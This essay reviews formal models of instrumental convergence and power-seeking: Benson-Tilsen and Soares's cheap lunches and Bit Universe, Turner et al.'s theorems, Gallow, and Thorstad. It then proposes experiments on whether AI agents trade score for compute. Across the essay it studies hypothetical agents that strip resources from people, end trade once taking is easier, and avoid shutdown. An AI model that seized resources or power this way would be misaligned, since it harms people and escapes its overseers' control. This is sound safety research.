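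Waiting starts to pay once everything the civilisation controls has reached the same temperature and it can use only the difference from the background radiation. If a store with constant heat capacity C is at temperature T_R and the radiation is at T, the civilisation can erase at most

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant. With a store at 300 kelvin, waiting for the radiation to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.3 would increase N about 10.5-fold. If the civilisation used the store at 3 kelvin and then kept using each small difference as it appeared, it would gain almost nothing from the further cooling.

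Even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the civilisation would not have to wait. As long as it had matter to build with, it could build insulated boxes, trap radiation inside, and use them as further stores that can absorb entropy. They conclude that until it has taken control of all accessible matter and fully used it, a civilisation capable of reversible computing has no reason to wait. The cooling of space is therefore an additional reason to take as much matter as possible, including matter with no usable energy of its own.

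Both arguments give an agent with an unlimited goal reasons to acquire resources early, but they differ on when to use them. This difference matters more for an agent that wants a large but fixed amount of computing. If waiting multiplied the value of energy by 10³⁰, such an agent might need nothing beyond its own planet. If Bennett and colleagues are right, the agent can't make up for a lack of matter by waiting. They caution, however, that their model leaves out the falling density of the radiation and may not describe the real universe, and the same problem could undermine the original argument.

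## What formal models and experiments show about the link

The models so far all assume a rule for how technology and resources combine, such as output equal to A×R. Other researchers have tried to prove, without assuming such a rule, that agents will acquire resources or keep their options open. They assume little more than that an agent picks its best available plan. Their results support the idea that resources are useful to many agents, but don't establish that resources become more useful as technology improves.

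### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, and it can use up, return or produce resources. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

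Benson-Tilsen and Soares count anything that makes an action available as a resource, including technology, meaning machines and techniques. For example, an agent with ore can replace it with metal only if it also has a smelter. They treat space travel in the same way, so the agent can't affect distant regions until it has obtained and spent whatever the voyage requires.

They then ask whether the agent will leave a region alone if it doesn't care what happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for such a region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and some action produces new ones. Their example is producing solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but later pays it back. (Strictly, this fits the definition only if building the panels and recovering the energy count as a single action.)

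"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a "cheap lunch" as a way of acting in a region that yields more resources than it uses. Its Theorem 1 shows that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the region. This is because the agent can ignore resources it doesn't need, so having them never makes its plan worse. Another optimal plan might still leave the region alone.

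Theorem 2 gives conditions under which every optimal plan takes new resources from the region. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose there is also a plan for the other regions that would achieve U, and that:

- the cheap lunch uses only resources that this plan leaves free;
- the cheap lunch supplies the extra resources the plan needs, when it needs them; and
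- U is greater than u.

The proof is short. Any plan that takes nothing new from the region achieves at most u elsewhere, while combining the cheap lunch with the better plan achieves U. The agent doesn't care what happens in the region itself, so that doesn't affect the comparison. Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most c, the better plan must achieve more than u + c for the result to hold.

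Applying their model to the Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who claims a superintelligent agent with no interest in people would leave them alone must show that the resources here aren't worth collecting. They find that implausible, since a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in biomass. Larger supplies elsewhere wouldn't make the agent leave these alone, because it could collect both. The model also predicts that an agent will trade with people only while it gains more from trading than from taking their resources. An invention that made taking easier could therefore end the trade, even if the resources became no more valuable to the agent.

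### What Theorem 2 leaves open

A new technique may raise U by letting the agent do more with extra resources, raise u by letting it do more without them, or both. Theorem 2 requires only that U is larger than u, so it doesn't establish whether the gap between them grows or shrinks as the agent's technology improves.

Suppose an agent wants one copper wire, worth 1 to it. There is free copper ore in a region it doesn't care about, and it might also have a recipe for making wire. Here is what it can achieve in two versions of the case:

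| What the agent has | If it needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe only | 0 | 1 |
| Ore only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the agent needs both the ore and the recipe to make a wire, the ore is useless to it until it learns the recipe. After that, Theorem 2 applies and every optimal plan takes the ore. But the agent might instead be able to trade the ore for a wire, or use the recipe to make one from scrap it already has. Then every optimal plan takes the ore if the agent lacks the recipe. An agent that knows the recipe gains nothing from the ore, though it might still take it, since doing so does no harm.

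Both versions satisfy all the model's assumptions. In supermodularity terms, the recipe and the ore are complements in one version and substitutes in the other. The model therefore allows technology to either increase or decrease an agent's reason to acquire resources.

Treating technology as a resource also means that a recipe the agent is using in one region isn't available in another at the same step, because the agent in the model has to divide its resources among regions. That is realistic for a smelter, but people can use an idea in any number of places at once, as Romer pointed out. A modeler could give the agent many copies of the recipe, but would have to list them all in advance. Without the copies, the model understates how useful one idea is to an agent with resources in many regions.

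The agent also already knows what every possible plan would achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could maximise in this way, and that their model handles computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act once every hundred steps until it gets better resources. They suggest that a model of an agent with limited abilities might reveal reasons to acquire computing power, or information about truths that are hard to compute. Such a model would be much more relevant to whether invention needs resources, since their present agent can acquire technology without having to discover it.

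### Adding an invention to the Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care more about some regions than others.

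Suppose the agent doesn't care about region h, and the regions it does care about contain at least m zeros. Then every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one. If two bits were left in h and there was still a 0 elsewhere, the agent could burn one of them to turn that 0 into a 1. If there were no zeros left elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bits in the regions it cares about that it could have saved by burning bits in h instead. The assumption about zeros ensures the agent has enough use for the energy.

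In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, flipping a bit always takes the same amount of energy. We can extend the example by adding an invention that halves that amount, so that one unit of energy flips two bits. For simplicity, suppose that the agent can burn only the 100 bits in region h, that it burns no more than it needs, and that it cares equally about all the other regions.

| Zeros to flip | Bits burned before | Bits burned after | Zeros flipped before | Zeros flipped after |
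|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 150 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With only 80 zeros to flip, the agent can flip them all with or without the invention, but the invention lets it burn 40 fewer bits. With 1,000 zeros, it burns all 100 bits in both cases, but each bit flips twice as many zeros after the invention. The invention reduces burning whenever there are fewer than 200 zeros. It never increases burning here, because the agent loses nothing it values by burning bits in h and so already burns every bit it can use.

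This changes if the agent cares about region h. Suppose all 100 bits in h are 1s, and the agent values each of them 1.5 times as much as a 1 elsewhere. Burning a bit then loses 1.5. Before the invention it gains only 1, so the agent leaves h alone. After the invention it gains 2, and with 1,000 zeros to flip, the agent burns the whole region, losing 150 and gaining 200.

Theorem 3 gives the same answer. The state of h can matter by at most 150, and burning the region gains only 100 elsewhere before the invention but 200 after it. With 80 zeros, the gain can't exceed 80, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the agent still does better by burning 40 bits, since it loses 60 and gains 80. So the invention raises the number of bits burned from 0 to 40, even though the task is limited. If another invention halved the energy again, the agent would burn only 20.

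Under the original rules, the agent could also burn the zeros it wanted to flip. If it has 1,000 of them and doesn't care about region h, it can end up with 550 ones before the invention and 733 after it. Without h, it would end up with 500 and 666. The invention therefore raises the value of h from 50 ones to 67, an increase of about a third rather than a doubling. The invention also makes the agent's other fuel go further, so the agent depends less on h than it would if h were its only source of energy.

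### Keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an agent whose goal is fixed, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which actions are best for most goals. They use a Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. The agent's goal is a reward function that assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, sometimes counting later rewards for less.

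"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. The measure is the average reward per step that the agent could secure from its next step onward, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state expects an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in expects 2/3, since it will choose the better one. With n states to choose from, it expects n/(n + 1).

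Suppose now that each state the agent can reach by going left has a counterpart it can reach by going right, and that going right also leads to some further options. For any goal that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a goal that makes right better. So at least as many of these rearranged goals favour right as favour left, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the same states. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that optimal policies "tend" to keep options open.

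A related result applies to the video game Pac-Man. If moving left would kill the player, that move leads to a single "game over" state, while moving elsewhere leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. An agent that maximises its average reward over time should therefore avoid dying under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the future tend to gather resources, to the detriment of other agents. An action that leads to more power also isn't always better for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often.

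An example with the same numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to only two of them. The best of three towns is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so the long road gives the agent more power. But if the agent would rather arrive sooner, it should take the long road only when the town the short road misses is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Similarly, a laboratory could give an agent more options but delay most of the things it might want to do.

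Even if technology and resources both give an agent more options, they may not be complements by this measure. Suppose the agent can reach one final state with neither the recipe nor the ore, two with either one alone, and four with both. Its power is then 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. The ore doubles the number of options whether or not the agent has the recipe, but it adds about 0.17 to the agent's power without the recipe and only about 0.13 with it. In this example, the two would be complements only if having both gave the agent at least six options. Each additional option adds less power when the agent already has many, much as additional output is worth less to an agent whose goal has diminishing returns.

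### Options that nobody had listed

A fixed list of states is a poor fit for invention, which often matters because it adds possibilities that the list left out. Before the discovery of fission, someone modelling Sengier's choices about his uranium could have listed states in which he sold it for glazes, stored it or left it in the mine, but would have had no reason to list one in which it powered a city.

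A modeller could include an invention as an action that leads to a larger part of the list of states. The results of Turner and colleagues would then often favour that action, which gives some support to the idea that most agents have reason to improve their technology. But the modeller would have to know in advance what the invention would make possible. The agent would too, because an optimal policy already takes every state into account.

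If the list of states grows, the agent's goal also becomes unclear. A reward function for the old list doesn't assign a value to a new state. Turner and colleagues' argument compares ways of rearranging rewards among known states, so it doesn't show how much an agent would value a new one. An agent with a simple goal might still be able to value new states. The pi-computing agent, for example, could value an unexpected kind of computer by how many digits it would compute. But then whether the invention gives the agent a reason to acquire more resources depends on its goal, not on the number of new states.

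### Would an agent with random desires invent or acquire?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent whose goal is unknown, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He supposes that the agent's value for each way the world could turn out is drawn at random, independently of the others. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, so a plan that includes inventing something or acquiring resources has no advantage over any particular plan that doesn't.

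Gallow does find that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to make choices that give it more options later. He doesn't find a general tendency to develop technology or acquire resources. He thinks the preference for leaving less to chance gives the agent some reason to avoid new technology, because its results are hard to predict. A goal can also be urgent. If an agent only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop better technology would slow it down.

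One reply is that Gallow's examples don't include the relevant actions. Agents develop inventions and acquire resources to put themselves in a better position for later actions, so the important comparison is between first steps rather than complete plans. Suppose an agent can either skip an invention, which leads to one outcome, or develop it and then choose among nine others. If the values of all ten outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each has a 10% chance of being the best. Either of two plans is equally likely to be better than the other, as Gallow says, but the best plan has a 90% chance of beginning with the invention.

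Gallow also finds that agents tend to make choices that lead to more choices. He gives a similar example in which an agent can take today's prize or wait for others. But he warns that a preference for more choices isn't the same as a preference for power or survival. For example, an agent with random desires might well choose a round of Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option would end the game and surviving the roulette would bring further decisions.

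We can use the same counting to ask whether an invention makes a resource more attractive. Suppose taking some ore leads to one outcome and leaving it leads to another, so an agent with random desires takes it half the time. If an invention gives the ore nine possible uses, the agent takes it nine times in ten. If the invention instead gives the agent nine options that require leaving the ore alone, the agent takes it one time in ten. So for agents with random desires, whether technology and resources are complements depends on whether the technology adds options that use the resource or options that require leaving it alone.

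All these figures assume that the agent values each outcome independently, which is rarely true of real goals. If the nine uses for the ore are nine colours of paint and the agent doesn't care about colour, they are effectively one outcome, and the agent again takes the ore half the time. But an agent that likes paperclips will probably like all the outcomes with many paperclips, and metal would help it reach most of them.

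### Counting goals and designing them

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises the same problem about counting. Thorstad imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent might count a different number of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' results imply that agents tend to enter it.

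Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state, in which case we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. Or the agent might tend to enter Dreamland, in which case its designers could make it safe by offering it a Dreamland. New possibilities created by invention therefore increase an agent's reason to acquire resources only if they differ in ways that matter to the agent.

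Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions about AI systems from what holds for most possible goals, because people choose the goals that these systems get. Someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her has more bad options than good ones, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her. This objection is strongest against claims about what AI systems will probably do. It has less force against the claim that technology raises the value of resources for a given goal, which doesn't depend on how the agent got the goal.

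Thorstad points out that the designers of the agent in the Bit Universe presumably decide how much it cares about each region. He thinks they could easily give a large weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then use resources from other regions to improve it. But the invention in the extended example makes this harder. If all the bits in region h are 1s, a weight of 1.5 protects them before the invention, but protecting them afterwards takes a weight of at least 2. Each further halving of the energy per flip doubles the weight needed, so a weight chosen for one level of technology could be too small at the next.

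This problem doesn't affect every kind of protection. Thorstad suggests that designers might limit an agent's utility, make it averse to risk or forbid certain actions. A strict rule against burning anything in h would work as well after the invention as before, as long as the agent kept following it. A limit on utility might not, since the agent in the extended example started burning bits in h even when it had only 80 zeros to flip.

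Thorstad accepts that an agent might strip resources from a region it doesn't care about, but finds this unsurprising. He concludes that the theorems, like the other defences of convergence he criticises, don't establish extreme power-seeking. They also don't establish the more modest claim that technology makes resources more valuable, because that claim needs further assumptions about what the agent wants and what its inventions do.

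### Testing the link with AI systems

These models describe agents that choose optimally. Turner and colleagues note that policies learned in complex environments are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Finding out whether a real AI system seeks more resources as its technology improves therefore also requires experiments.

Comparing a weak language model with a strong one wouldn't be enough to establish the link, because the two usually differ in their training as well as their capability. The stronger model might ask for more compute because it learned to from examples, or because it follows its instructions better. The wording of those instructions also matters, because a prompt that tells an agent to get the best possible result whatever it takes gives it something close to a linear goal.

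A more informative experiment would keep the model and prompt the same and change only the model's tools. Experimenters could give an agent a task, some compute, and the option to give up part of its final score for more compute. In half the runs, they would also give it a better algorithm. If the agent was willing to give up more of its score for the same extra compute in those runs, that would be evidence that it treats technology and compute as complements.

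The experimenters would also need to measure how much the extra compute helps, with and without the algorithm, because the agent might misjudge the benefit. They could then compare a limited task with an open-ended one. The extended Bit Universe suggests that, if compute is cheap enough for the agent to buy all it can use, a better algorithm should make it buy less for the limited task. For an open-ended task, the agent should be willing to pay more for each unit, even if it was already buying the most the experimenters allowed.

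In METR's NanoGPT experiment, people kept finding improvements after the AI agents had mostly stopped. This is only indirect evidence about the link, because people and AI agents differ in much more than capability, and the experiment measured what the agents achieved with compute, not whether they would try to get more.

Testing the effect of better thinking would be harder than testing the effect of better tools. Experimenters could let the same model think for longer before each action, without changing its training. But longer thinking also uses compute, which they would have to count separately from the compute the agent uses to carry out the task.
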